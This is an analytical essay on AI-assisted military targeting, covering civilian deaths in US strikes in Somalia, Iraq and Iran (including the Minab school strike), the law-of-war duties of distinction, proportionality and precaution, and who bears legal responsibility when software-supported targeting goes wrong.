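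Faster software doesn't oblige anyone to spend the time it saves on checking. Schuyler Moore, US Central Command's chief technology officer, said in 2024 that "the benefit that you get from algorithms is speed", as quoted in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). In the interview that Democracy Now! replayed, Palantir's Shyam Sankar praised the software as an "Iron Man suit" and talked about how many more targets one person could plan, but neither he nor Moore was describing longer checks.

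The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-harm teams by about 90 percent, so it was not using the time saved to strengthen the review most directly concerned with protecting civilians. The argument that saving time improves review would hold if a commander kept the number of targets steady and gave reviewers the extra hours. The rechecking tool that Palantir added after Minab might also help, but nobody has published evidence that it has reduced mistaken strikes.

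### Harm per strike and total harm

Even if AI makes each strike safer, more civilians can die overall, because:

civilian deaths = number of strikes × civilian deaths per strike

If a force carries out twice as many strikes, civilian deaths per strike have to fall by half to keep the total the same. With five times as many strikes, they have to fall by 80 percent.

Defenders of AI targeting can reply that this matters only if the force carries out strikes it would not otherwise have made. A force that hits 13,000 targets in 38 days might otherwise have hit the same 13,000 over a year, and a shorter war may spare civilians in other ways. This argument is good when the target list is fixed, but much weaker when software keeps adding to the list, as the officers who used Lavender in Gaza said it did.

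Better information also doesn't protect civilians whose deaths the commander has already accepted. If the rules allow 15 civilian deaths for one junior militant, an accurate count of the family at home may not prevent the strike. Manson made a similar point about Israel's forces in GZERO Media's *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed about their civilian harm* (2026), describing AI and policy as "absolutely interlinked".

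### Somalia before and after Maven

Somalia is the closest case to a before-and-after test. Manson reports that Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an air base where US special forces were stationed. Shabibi used Airwars' records to compare the two years before that date with the two years after, and The Intercept published the analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The counts below come from Bot Mutiny's summary, and the deaths per strike and the ratios are calculated from those counts.

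| | Two years before | Two years after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.39 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.16 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.32 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | About 1.4 |

Deaths rose threefold because there were 2.39 times as many strikes and 1.32 times as many deaths per strike. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 60 civilians instead of 79. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the increase in strikes, and about 19 from the increase in deaths per strike.

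The strikes that harmed civilians did not become deadlier. About nine of the earlier strikes harmed civilians, killing 25 people, or 2.8 per strike. About 31 of the later strikes did, killing 79, or 2.5 per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven to one in five, but that could be chance. If the strikes are treated as independent, the 95 percent interval for the change runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

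Over a longer period, civilian deaths per action fell. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* gives older Airwars totals by presidency. Under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, 67 confirmed and alleged actions killed at least 59 civilians, or 0.88 per action. In Donald Trump's first term, 276 actions killed at least 134, or 0.49 per action. These totals include ground operations, so this comparison is imperfect too, but it casts doubt on the rise in harm per strike. Both sets of figures show a rise in the number of strikes and in total deaths.

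### Other causes of the rise

Other things besides Maven changed in 2017. In March, Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" (The Intercept, 2019). Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that they would not harm civilians. The new rules lowered that standard and moved approval from the White House down the chain of command, according to Oladipo (2026) in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*. According to Bot Mutiny, the United States also began to use private contractors more extensively.

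Looser rules would likely lead to more strikes and more deaths per strike, and Airwars found both. Maven was meant to find more targets faster, so it would likely lead to more strikes too. The totals therefore can't distinguish the effects of looser rules from those of Maven.

The timing further weakens the comparison, because the new rules came in nine months before Maven and so already applied for more than a third of the "before" period. Comparing April to November 2017 with the same months of 2018 would be more informative, since the rules were loose in both periods and only the later one had Maven. But that comparison would include fewer strikes, so chance would affect the result more.

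It is also unclear how much anyone used Maven at first, because the operators in Somalia disconnected the early software. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, Manson writes that it "may as well have been in a closet". Any strikes in those months count as "after Maven" even though they were carried out without it. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known wars. If commanders there worried less about mistakes, civilians could have died as a result, with or without AI.

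Outsiders can't tell which of the 153 later strikes used AI, because the information is classified. Shabibi acknowledges this and writes that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role from a large enough sample.

Some of the increase may come from better record-keeping. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the data on strikes before 2019. Airwars took over in spring 2019, and its nine-month review found significantly more locally reported harm than was previously known (Airwars, 2020). The review also covered the older strikes, but witnesses to a 2016 strike were probably harder to find by then than witnesses to a 2019 strike.

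The official figures are not a useful alternative. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command still maintained in early 2020 that hundreds of airstrikes and commando missions over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018.

Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm in Somalia. However, his headline pairs the arrival of AI with "increased civilian harm", which suggests that AI was the cause, and the figures are poor evidence for that. The change in the rules could have masked a modest benefit or a modest harm from Maven.

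### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

A case from Iraq shows how little the military may know. On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in response to a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car, and the blast killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who, according to his family, was standing a few metres away. The Pentagon later accepted that it had killed one civilian that night, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi. His family received a condolence letter signed by the Air Force chief of staff.

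Later that month Moore said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats", she told Bloomberg. If they helped identify the parked car, al-Rawi is the first civilian whom any military has acknowledged killing in an AI-assisted strike.

When Airwars and The Independent asked about this in 2026, a Central Command spokesperson first replied that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. The two statements are compatible if the investigators worked from a file that doesn't record the use of AI, since they would have found no sign of it whether or not it was used. Airwars has read hundreds of the US military's civilian-harm assessments and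 found none that examined the technology used to select the target.

On the family's account, this looks like a surroundings error. Maven may have had no role, or it may have helped pick out the car. The car may well have been a lawful target, in which case it would matter whether any person or program had checked for people standing nearby. The published record doesn't show whether this was done.

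If the command can't tell which strikes used AI, it can't calculate how often those strikes kill civilians. Its officers would then have no better basis than Airwars has for saying whether the software has made strikes safer.

### Data that would settle the question

Gary Marcus argues in *Is AI already killing people by accident?* that nobody will really know whether AI is helping or hurting until the military carries out empirical studies of collateral damage. Marcus is a prominent critic of current AI, but defenders of Maven should want the same studies.

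The first requirement is a record of whether staff used AI in each strike and for what, since software that proposes targets and software that warns of a child nearby could have opposite effects. This should be feasible, because Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Project Maven, already puts a standard disclosure on AI-generated intelligence products. Staff would have to copy that disclosure into the strike file.

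The record should also include the rules in force, the type of target and the time of day. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that an investigation backed by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism reviewed 884 US air operations and found that night attacks caused the largest share of civilian casualties. A former Pentagon official explained that suspects are easier to find at home at night, when their families are also there. If a force used AI mostly by day, its AI-assisted strikes would look safer than they were.

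Someone outside the chain of command then has to count the dead, because Africa Command's count was so far from everyone else's. Disclosure is getting worse. Oladipo notes that the command has paused giving casualty estimates to reporters.

With such records, a study would need a large but feasible number of strikes. If one strike in five harms civilians without AI and one in seven does with it, researchers would need about 680 strikes with AI and 680 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Somalia had far too few strikes in the years Airwars compared, but the war with Iran had more than enough.

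Simply comparing strikes made with and without AI could still mislead, because commanders might use AI on the hardest targets. A force could avoid this by adding an AI search for civilians to a random half of its planned strikes, while keeping the usual checks on all of them. It could also run the software on stored video from before past strikes, including the one in Kabul, and count how many civilians it marks and how many false warnings it gives. The video test is cheap and endangers nobody, but it would not show whether a crew in a hurry would have acted on the warnings.

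All of this measures harm per strike. To estimate total harm, researchers would also need to know how many strikes the force would have carried out without AI. Planning records could help if they show which targets staff used to drop for lack of time. A comparison with another war in which the United States loosened its rules in 2017 but brought in Maven later could also help. Iraq and Syria don't fit because Maven arrived there in the same month as it did in Somalia.

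## What the law of war requires before an attack

A strike can break the law of war even in a campaign with a very low error rate, because lawyers judge each strike by what the attacker knew and did before it. Most of the written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must aim only at military targets (distinction), must not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the military gain (proportionality), and must take practicable steps to avoid mistakes and casualties (precautions).

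### The rules in the treaty

Article 48 contains the basic rule of distinction. The parties to a war must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives.

Under Article 52(2), an object counts as military only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The warehouse in the port town meets this test while it holds anti-ship missiles. Once the navy moves them out for good, the warehouse is a civilian building again, even if an old database entry still lists it as military.

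The test applies to each building separately. Duke University's *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026), a commentary fairly sympathetic to the US military, places the school on an active Revolutionary Guard missile base. Even if that is right, the attackers needed a reason to treat the school itself as a military target.

When in doubt, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian (Article 50(1)) and must presume that a place normally used by civilians, such as a house or a school, is not serving a military purpose (Article 52(3)). These presumptions protect people only if the attacker has doubts. The staff who handled the Minab file were reportedly highly confident that the site was a Guard facility, so they would have seen no reason to apply them.

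Article 51 bans attacks on civilians, who lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. It also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one. Under the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b), an attack is also indiscriminate if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", even if the bomb lands exactly where the crew aimed it.

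Article 57 covers precautions. Attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, and before and during a strike on the warehouse they would have to:

- do everything feasible to verify that it is a military objective;
- choose a weapon and a time that minimise harm to civilians, such as the family in the caretaker's flat;
- refrain from attacking if the expected harm would be excessive, and cancel or suspend the attack if they learn that the harm would be excessive or that the warehouse isn't military;
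- warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit it;
- pick a different target if it offers a similar advantage and endangers fewer civilians.

### Which states the rules bind

About 175 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, France, Germany, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. The protocol therefore did not govern the American strikes on Iran or Israel's war in Gaza.

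Customary law consists of rules that states generally follow because they consider them legally binding. It binds even states that never joined a treaty containing the same rules. In a 2005 study, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, concluded that distinction, proportionality and precautions are customary rules, as is the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. The US government criticised the study's methods but accepts all three principles as binding.

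The rules for cases where a target's status is in doubt are more contested. Earlier editions of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual said that customary international law contained no presumption of civilian status. The Pentagon revised the manual in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

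This American wording is much closer to the treaty, under which doubt is enough to prevent an attack. But it still lets information pointing to a military target overcome the presumption when some doubt remains. An entry in the official target database could be such information, provided that staff have also taken feasible steps to check it.

Even states that joined the treaty read it differently. The University of Western Australia's *Six months into the US‑Iran war, will there be any accountability* (2026) gives the strict reading, in which any doubt about a site makes it civilian. When Britain ratified the treaty in 1998, it declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only when "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information.

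### What counts as feasible

The protocol doesn't define "feasible". Britain and several other states understand it as what is practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The Pentagon uses much the same definition. Its manual lists factors for commanders to weigh, such as how likely a precaution is to protect civilians, how much time and money it would take, whether it would endanger their own troops, and how it would affect the mission.

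The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol is stricter. It says that although those planning an attack depend on information from others, they must ask for more if they have even slight doubt, and order further reconnaissance if necessary.

In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign and described the duty to verify targets as "high but not absolute". Commanders must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating intelligence, and must direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets. Within those limits, commanders and aircrews have some discretion over which resources to use.

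The committee's point about a system matters for targeting software because a failure to verify can start years before the strike. On this view, a force that keeps important notes in a tool not linked to its target database has a problem with precautions before anyone proposes a target. Lawfare applies similar reasoning to Minab, arguing that failing to update no-strike lists could itself be a violation. Amnesty International concludes that relying on outdated intelligence about the school would be a serious breach of the duty to verify.

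### Does a fast tempo shrink the duty?

If feasibility depends on the circumstances, a commander who orders 1,000 strikes in a day might seem to reduce his own duty by hurrying. Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, two scholars of international law, warned in a 2024 essay on the "need" for speed that the pursuit of faster targeting harms civilians because it displaces the human judgement on which precautions depend.

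The legal argument against excusing self-imposed haste is that the attacker created the shortage of time. If lawyers asked only what was possible with the time and staff available, any army could excuse careless targeting by setting an early deadline or dismissing the specialists who look for civilians. During the negotiations, some delegations wanted feasibility to include everything relevant to the success of military operations. The ICRC's commentary called this too broad, on the related ground that a commander could invoke success in general to neglect his humanitarian duties.

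Defenders of fast operations reply that speed can be a military necessity. A force that destroys radars, launchers and headquarters within an hour may lose fewer pilots than one that takes a week while the enemy disperses. It may also prevent missiles from hitting its own cities. States agreed to a rule that takes military considerations into account, and speed is one of them.

Speed counts, but it justifies skipping a check only if the check would have slowed the attack or given it away. For a fixed site on the first day of a war, this is rarely true. Even if surprise requires every missile to arrive in the same hour, staff can examine the buildings in the months beforehand, and the enemy won't notice an analyst looking at an old satellite image. Someone who rejects self-imposed haste as an excuse would take every unchecked building off the first day's list, while someone who relies on military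 necessity could keep a building on it if delay would harm the military operation, but would struggle to explain why nobody had taken five minutes to look the building up.

Lawyers may disagree about how long a crew should wait before attacking a fleeting target. If the crew see a launcher raising its missile, they have to decide before it fires, and both views would allow them to act on what they see. If the launcher is only parked, a lawyer who distrusts haste would tell them to keep watching until they are sure what it is and who is nearby, while one who gives more weight to necessity would point out that it may drive off and fire tomorrow. The answer should depend on how likely the crew are to lose it and how much they would learn by waiting. If they can't tell whether it is a launcher or a water tanker, the presumption in favour of civilians applies however little time they have.

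The law of war applies equally to aggressors and defenders. Otherwise each side would call the other the aggressor and claim looser rules for itself. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), a commentary by an international lawyer, calls the American and Israeli attack an act of aggression, but the United States was not entitled to less latitude because it chose to go to war. Its choice of date is still relevant, because it means staff could have had more time.

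### Can a known error rate make an attack unlawful?

The law of war sets no maximum error rate, and an army could hardly fight if it waited for certainty. But a commander who knows how often his system is wrong cannot claim to be sure of a target that nobody has checked. If an audit finds that one name in ten is wrong, as Israeli staff reportedly found with Lavender, he has reason to doubt every unchecked name on the list and must order a check if one is feasible.

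The law is less clear about what a commander may do when doubt remains after every feasible check. Read literally, Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I would rule out almost any strike on a person in civilian clothes, because some doubt nearly always remains. No state seems to have published a percentage at which doubt becomes substantial. Striking a man despite a 10 percent chance that he is a civilian is very hard to defend if he sleeps at home every night, which leaves time for an analyst to compare his voice with an old recording.

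Courts have dealt with error rates mostly in cases about inaccurate weapons. In 2007 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Milan Martić, a leader of the Croatian Serbs, partly for rocket attacks on Zagreb in 1995. His forces had fired unguided rockets with cluster warheads from near the limit of their range, and the judges found that the rockets could not hit a specific target in the city. Judges have found smaller errors harder to assess. In the 2011 case against the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, the tribunal's trial judges treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of unlawful shelling. The appeal judges rejected the 200-metre limit a year later because the trial judges had not explained how they arrived at it.

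Where an army uses a weapon also matters. *The UN Report and Indiscriminate Attacks in Yemen* (Just Security, 2019) explains the ICRC's view that a weapon may be accurate enough for a sparsely populated area but not for a crowded one. By the same reasoning, an army could use a detector that gives many false alarms if it were searching open sea, but in a town it could not act on the detector's output without checking it.

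The comparison with rockets is limited because analysts can check a nominated target before anyone fires, but nobody can recheck a rocket after launch. The relevant error rate is the share of approved targets that are wrong. A force that checks nominations thoroughly may well be acting lawfully even if its detector is poor, and using a better detector without any checks may still be unlawful.

The proportionality rule does little to protect someone wrongly identified as a target. Suppose a man on the target list lives with five relatives, a bomb would kill everyone in the house, and the list is wrong about one man in ten. Allowing for that error raises the expected number of civilian deaths only from 5 to 5.1 and reduces the expected military gain by a tenth. These changes would alter very few decisions, so the man's main protection is the attacker's duty to verify who he is.

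Defenders of a campaign can also cite its overall record. According to Duke University's commentary, US forces struck more than 13,660 targets in Iran, while attention has focused on the school. This argument has some support from the committee that reviewed NATO's bombing, which thought that precautions that work in a very high percentage of cases are not necessarily inadequate if they fail in a few. A good record is evidence that the system as a whole is sound, but it doesn't show whether staff skipped a feasible check on one building.

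### Does proportionality apply strike by strike?

Article 51(5)(b) refers to "an attack", and lawyers disagree about how much that word covers. Britain declared that the military advantage means the advantage expected from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. This is reasonable for a coordinated operation, because bombing one radar may achieve little alone but may open a route for aircraft if the force destroys five others at the same time. But a commander who counts the benefit of all six strikes should also count the civilians all six would kill.

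A commander can't count winning the whole war as the military advantage of an attack. Almost any number of deaths would seem acceptable if weighed against victory, and victory is not the "concrete and direct" advantage that the article requires.

A force that carries out 1,000 proportionate strikes, each expected to kill two civilians, can expect to kill 2,000 civilians without breaking the proportionality rule. In 2000, judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal suggested in the Kupreškić case that repeated attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might be unlawful in their cumulative effect. A few months later, the committee on NATO's bombing doubted this, because it thought a series of lawful attacks could not become a crime merely because there were many of them. Most armies assess proportionality for each strike or operation, so software that multiplies the number of strikes can greatly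 increase total deaths without raising a new legal question.

The proportionality rule also depends on a correct description of the target. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) puts the number of pupils present at the Minab school at between 170 and 264. Staff who believed they were attacking a naval building presumably expected no pupils there, so a proportionality assessment would not have prevented the strike.

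### Does AI widen the duty?

AI can do some checks that no staff could have done by hand, such as comparing every site on a target list with current maps and business directories. Since attackers must do everything feasible, a force that owns such a tool arguably has to use it. The committee on NATO's bombing supports this view, saying that commanders must use the technical means available to them. An officer who approves a target without running the rechecking tool that Palantir added to Maven after Minab would now need a good reason for skipping it.

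The law already places stricter duties on a rich force than on a poor one in the same war, because a force with surveillance drones can feasibly verify more than one with binoculars. One objection is that this penalises armies for improving and might deter them from buying a tool that would later count against them in an inquiry. The deterrent is probably weak, because armies buy these tools mainly to find targets and can usually use the same data and software to check them.

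A stronger objection is that frequent false warnings from a tool could distract reviewers from better checks. A tool is worth requiring only if it helps people find more errors in practice.

Defenders of decision-support tools treat them as a way to comply with the law. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government argued that automation could make commanders more aware of civilians on the battlefield and improve their estimates of an attack's effects. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, has argued that the law doesn't forbid systems such as Lavender and the Gospel in themselves, and that their legality depends on how people use them.

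The ICRC agrees with part of this. In a 2019 position paper, it accepted that AI could help people make better decisions and comply with the law by collecting and analysing information faster. It also warned that the same tools could lead to worse decisions, and insisted that people must keep making the legal judgements. Amnesty International is more pessimistic, arguing that AI increases the risk of failures like the one at Minab. Still, all these positions make the benefit depend on a person having time to look at what the software found.

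### Honest and reasonable mistakes

An attacker who hits a school by mistake has not necessarily broken the law. *Mistakes of Fact When Using Lethal Force in International Law*, an analysis on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, concludes that under the law of war a mistake must be both honest and reasonable to excuse the attacker. The rules on precautions help determine whether a mistake is reasonable. Mistaking a school for a barracks may be reasonable if staff first checked recent images and public records, but it probably isn't if they checked nothing. Criminal law is more lenient, since an honest mistake can be a defence even if it was unreasonable.

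Lawyers judge reasonableness by what the attacker could have known at the time. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the Yugoslavia tribunal based its test on a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position who makes "reasonable use of the information available". The judges were discussing proportionality, but the phrase fits verification well. A school's public website counts as available if an analyst could have found it in minutes, even if nobody looked.

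The duty to take precautions binds the state as well as the officer who approves a strike. The officer who approved the Minab strike may have reasonably relied on an authoritative database, but one of the state's own analysts had recorded changes at the site in 2019. If lawyers examined only the final approval, the state could escape responsibility by keeping its information in separate tools that don't share data.

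A tribunal has held a state responsible for a mistaken attack that hit a school. In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft attacked the Ethiopian city of Mekele. Their lawful target was the airport, but they dropped cluster bombs on a neighbourhood with a school in it, killing more than 50 civilians. The commission that settled claims from the Eritrean-Ethiopian war was not convinced that Eritrea had meant to hit civilians, but in 2004 it found the country liable for failing to take all feasible precautions.

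### The UN mission's findings on Minab

The fullest official legal assessment of the Minab strike is a report by the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of three experts that the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022. The mission published the report (A/HRC/63/61) on 17 September 2026. In paragraph 126, which Opinio Juris reproduces, it found reasonable grounds to believe that American forces had carried out an indiscriminate attack that harmed civilians or their property, which is a war crime.

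The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, photographs and video. The mission attributed the strike to the United States because no other party to the war has Tomahawks and because of press reports about the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry. It found that the school was clearly identifiable and that nothing indicated military use, and it rejected the idea of a stray missile. KBC's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission considered the school "the intended point of impact" and cited survivors who said missiles had struck it twice.

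The UN mission concluded that the United States had not updated its targeting intelligence or verified that the building was a military objective. According to the Straits Times article *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission considered this worse than negligence because the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly about that possibility.

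The same news report adds a detail missing from earlier accounts, that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. This could be consistent with the outdated database entry. The entry would explain why staff thought the building was military, and the commander's reported presence would explain why they wanted to hit it that morning. But intelligence that a particular man is in a building at a particular hour is usually recent, and someone had to look at the site to confirm it. If they did, it is harder to understand how they missed a school with children arriving.

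Recklessness is the most disputable part of the finding, because it requires awareness of the risk. According to press accounts of the Pentagon's inquiry, the people involved were confident that they were attacking a Guard facility. If so, they could have been badly negligent without being reckless. The mission could argue that commanders knew the target database was unreliable and struck sites from it anyway, but it would need evidence that they knew.

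The label "indiscriminate" is also awkward for missiles that apparently hit the building their crews aimed at. It would fit if any attack on a civilian building counted as one not directed at a military objective, but then every case of mistaken identity would be an indiscriminate attack, however careful the attacker had been. The label fits better if the attackers didn't care enough to find out what the building was, which again depends on evidence about their state of mind.

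Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, summarises the mission's finding as a reckless failure of target verification and thinks the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. Another specialist, writing in Opinio Juris, finds the war crimes analysis unconvincing but has no doubt that the United States, Israel and Iran all committed war crimes during the conflict. Even if the case for a war crime is weak, the United States may still have breached the customary equivalent of Article 57, which doesn't require recklessness.

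The mission also examined a strike the same day on a sports complex in Lamerd. Local authorities say it killed at least 21 civilians. Rona reports that the mission found the attack disproportionate because of the weapon used, a missile that scatters fragments over a wide area. KBC reports that the mission called both strikes indiscriminate. These descriptions are compatible, since the protocol treats a disproportionate attack as indiscriminate. US Central Command denies that it struck Lamerd.

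"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. In UN inquiries it generally means enough reliable information for an ordinarily careful person to believe that something happened. Outlook India's *UN Mission Finds ‘Reasonable Grounds’ To Believe US Forces Committed War Crimes* notes that the mission is an investigative body separate from any court. The mission's report isn't binding, though courts could eventually use it.

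The mission also worked without American evidence. It asked Washington for information and received no reply. The newsletter article *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission sent three letters. The mission therefore couldn't examine the target folder or the computer logs, which would show what staff had checked and whether anyone had raised a doubt.

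According to KBC, a State Department official told reporters that the US government gave the report's findings no credibility. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said the military would "never target civilian targets", and in June President Trump said that nobody had attacked the school on purpose. Both statements deny a deliberate attack on civilians, but the mission's finding concerns recklessness and a failure to verify. To rebut that finding, the Pentagon would have to disclose what its staff did to check that the building was still a naval facility.

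## Who is responsible for a wrong target, and which rules apply

A state can break international law by bombing the wrong building even if nobody involved committed a crime. The lawfulness of the strike also does not depend on whether the company that supplied the targeting software kept to its contract. Arguments about AI and accountability often confuse state responsibility, individual criminal liability and contractual liability.

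### Six parties to one strike

Suppose aircraft bomb the warehouse in the port town and kill the caretaker's family. The navy had moved its missiles out last spring, so the building was no longer a lawful target. An intelligence analyst had reported the empty loading bays, but the keeper of the target database never changed the entry. The targeting software ranked the warehouse near the top of its list and didn't show how old the entry was. A targeting analyst took 40 seconds to confirm that the photograph showed the right building. A lawyer read a folder describing a missile store and advised that the strike was lawful. The commander approved the strike along with 200 others.

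| Party | What went wrong | Possible consequence | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database keeper | Left a false entry in place | Discipline for neglect | Too many entries and too few staff |
| Software maker | Ranked the entry without showing its age | A government claim for breach of contract | The contract may not have required a date |
| Targeting analyst | Checked the building's appearance but not its use | Discipline, or rarely prosecution | Superiors set the pace |
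| Lawyer | Relied on the folder | Discipline | Lawyers usually advise on facts that others supply |
| Commander | Didn't ask how staff had checked the targets | Discipline, or prosecution under military or international law | Believed the building was military |
| State | Held the right information and didn't use it | Compensation | Few courts can hear the case |

The case against the state is the easiest to make. Under articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Whatever its armed forces do in that capacity counts as its own conduct, even if they exceed their orders. A tribunal could consider the unused report, the old entry and the 40-second check together, and find that the state failed in its duty to verify the target. It wouldn't have to decide which employee was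 most at fault. The state couldn't blame the software either, because the army chose to rely on it.

Making a state pay is harder. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, needs the consent of both sides. Iran took the United States there over Iran Air Flight 655, and the two governments settled in 1996. The United States paid $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims without accepting legal liability. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, it paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the people killed and injured. In both cases a foreign government pressed the claim, and the caretaker's family would depend on their own government to do the same.

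The software maker owes its duties mainly to its customer. If the contract required the screen to show the date of each entry, the government could demand a repair or damages, but the family could not. American courts have also been unwilling to let victims sue on other grounds. Relatives of passengers on Flight 655 sued the United States and the companies that built the Aegis system. A federal appeals court dismissed the case, *Koohi v. United States*, in 1992. The judges reasoned that in combat nobody owes a duty of reasonable care to the people force is directed against, and that letting the relatives sue the manufacturers would create such a duty indirectly.

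Criminal guilt is personal and usually requires a guilty state of mind. In October 2015, the crew of an American gunship mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for a building the Taliban had seized, and killed 42 people. The military's inquiry found that some personnel had broken the law of war. The military disciplined 16 people but put nobody on trial. General Joseph Votel, then head of US Central Command, explained that the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

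### The claim that nobody is guilty

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for harm caused by learning machines that their makers and users cannot fully predict. Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007, arguing that nobody could fairly answer for the deaths they caused. Applied to software that only advises, the argument goes like this:

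1. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent.
2. Everyone who handled the target believed it was military, because the system presented it as military.
3. Software cannot be guilty of anything.
4. So nobody is guilty, although the attack killed people who should have been safe.

Intent matters most, and lawyers read it differently under different treaties. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime to intentionally direct attacks at civilians or civilian objects. On the usual reading, a commander must mean to hit them or know that he will in the ordinary course of events. If he only knows there is a 10 percent chance that the target is a civilian, he isn't guilty of this crime, however reckless the strike.

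Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully". The ICRC's commentary takes this to include recklessness, and the Yugoslavia tribunal agreed in the Galić case. On that reading, a commander could be guilty if they had seen an audit showing that one name in ten was wrong and still struck the whole list without further checks. A commander who honestly trusted a carelessly kept database probably could not be found guilty.

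High volume makes the intent rule even harder to apply. If each of 100 names has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all 100 are right is less than 1 in 30,000. The commander can be practically certain that he will kill someone who isn't a fighter, yet for each name he can say that the man probably was one. A prosecutor would have to persuade judges to treat the whole series as one attack, and no court seems to have settled whether that argument would succeed.

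There may also be no court that can hear a case about a wrong target. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the International Criminal Court, but the court can still try crimes committed on a member's territory, which in its view includes Gaza.

Command responsibility only partly fills the gap in accountability for wrong targets. A military commander can be guilty if he knew, or should have known, that his subordinates were committing crimes and failed to stop or punish them. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than intent. But the doctrine applies only if the subordinates committed a crime, and an analyst who misreads a photograph by honest mistake has not committed one.

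The gap in criminal responsibility exists even without AI. After the Belgrade embassy bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others, but nobody faced a war crimes trial. Software creates more chances for honest mistakes and makes them easier to defend. It could also make guilt easier to prove, because a log might record that the commander opened a warning about the target and approved the strike anyway.

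### The reply that people remain answerable

Critics of the idea of a responsibility gap point out that one person decided to rely on the software and another approved the strike. American military law punishes carelessness as well as intent. Neglect can make a service member guilty of dereliction of duty, and killing someone through culpable negligence is involuntary manslaughter. A commander who approved 201 targets without asking how anyone had checked them could face either charge if the evidence supported it. The state is responsible even if nobody intended harm.

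This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can be responsible. It is less reliable as a prediction that someone will be held responsible, because an army has to investigate and prosecute its own members. The Pentagon punished no one for the 2021 Kabul drone strike.

The wrong person may also be punished. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when a system he barely controls fails. In the warehouse case, that would be the targeting analyst. The log shows his name beside "accept" but may not name the officer who gave him 40 seconds for each target. Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, traced the Minab strike to people further back, some of whom neglected a database while others "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal" (quoted in O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure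 ‘ultimate human responsibility’*).

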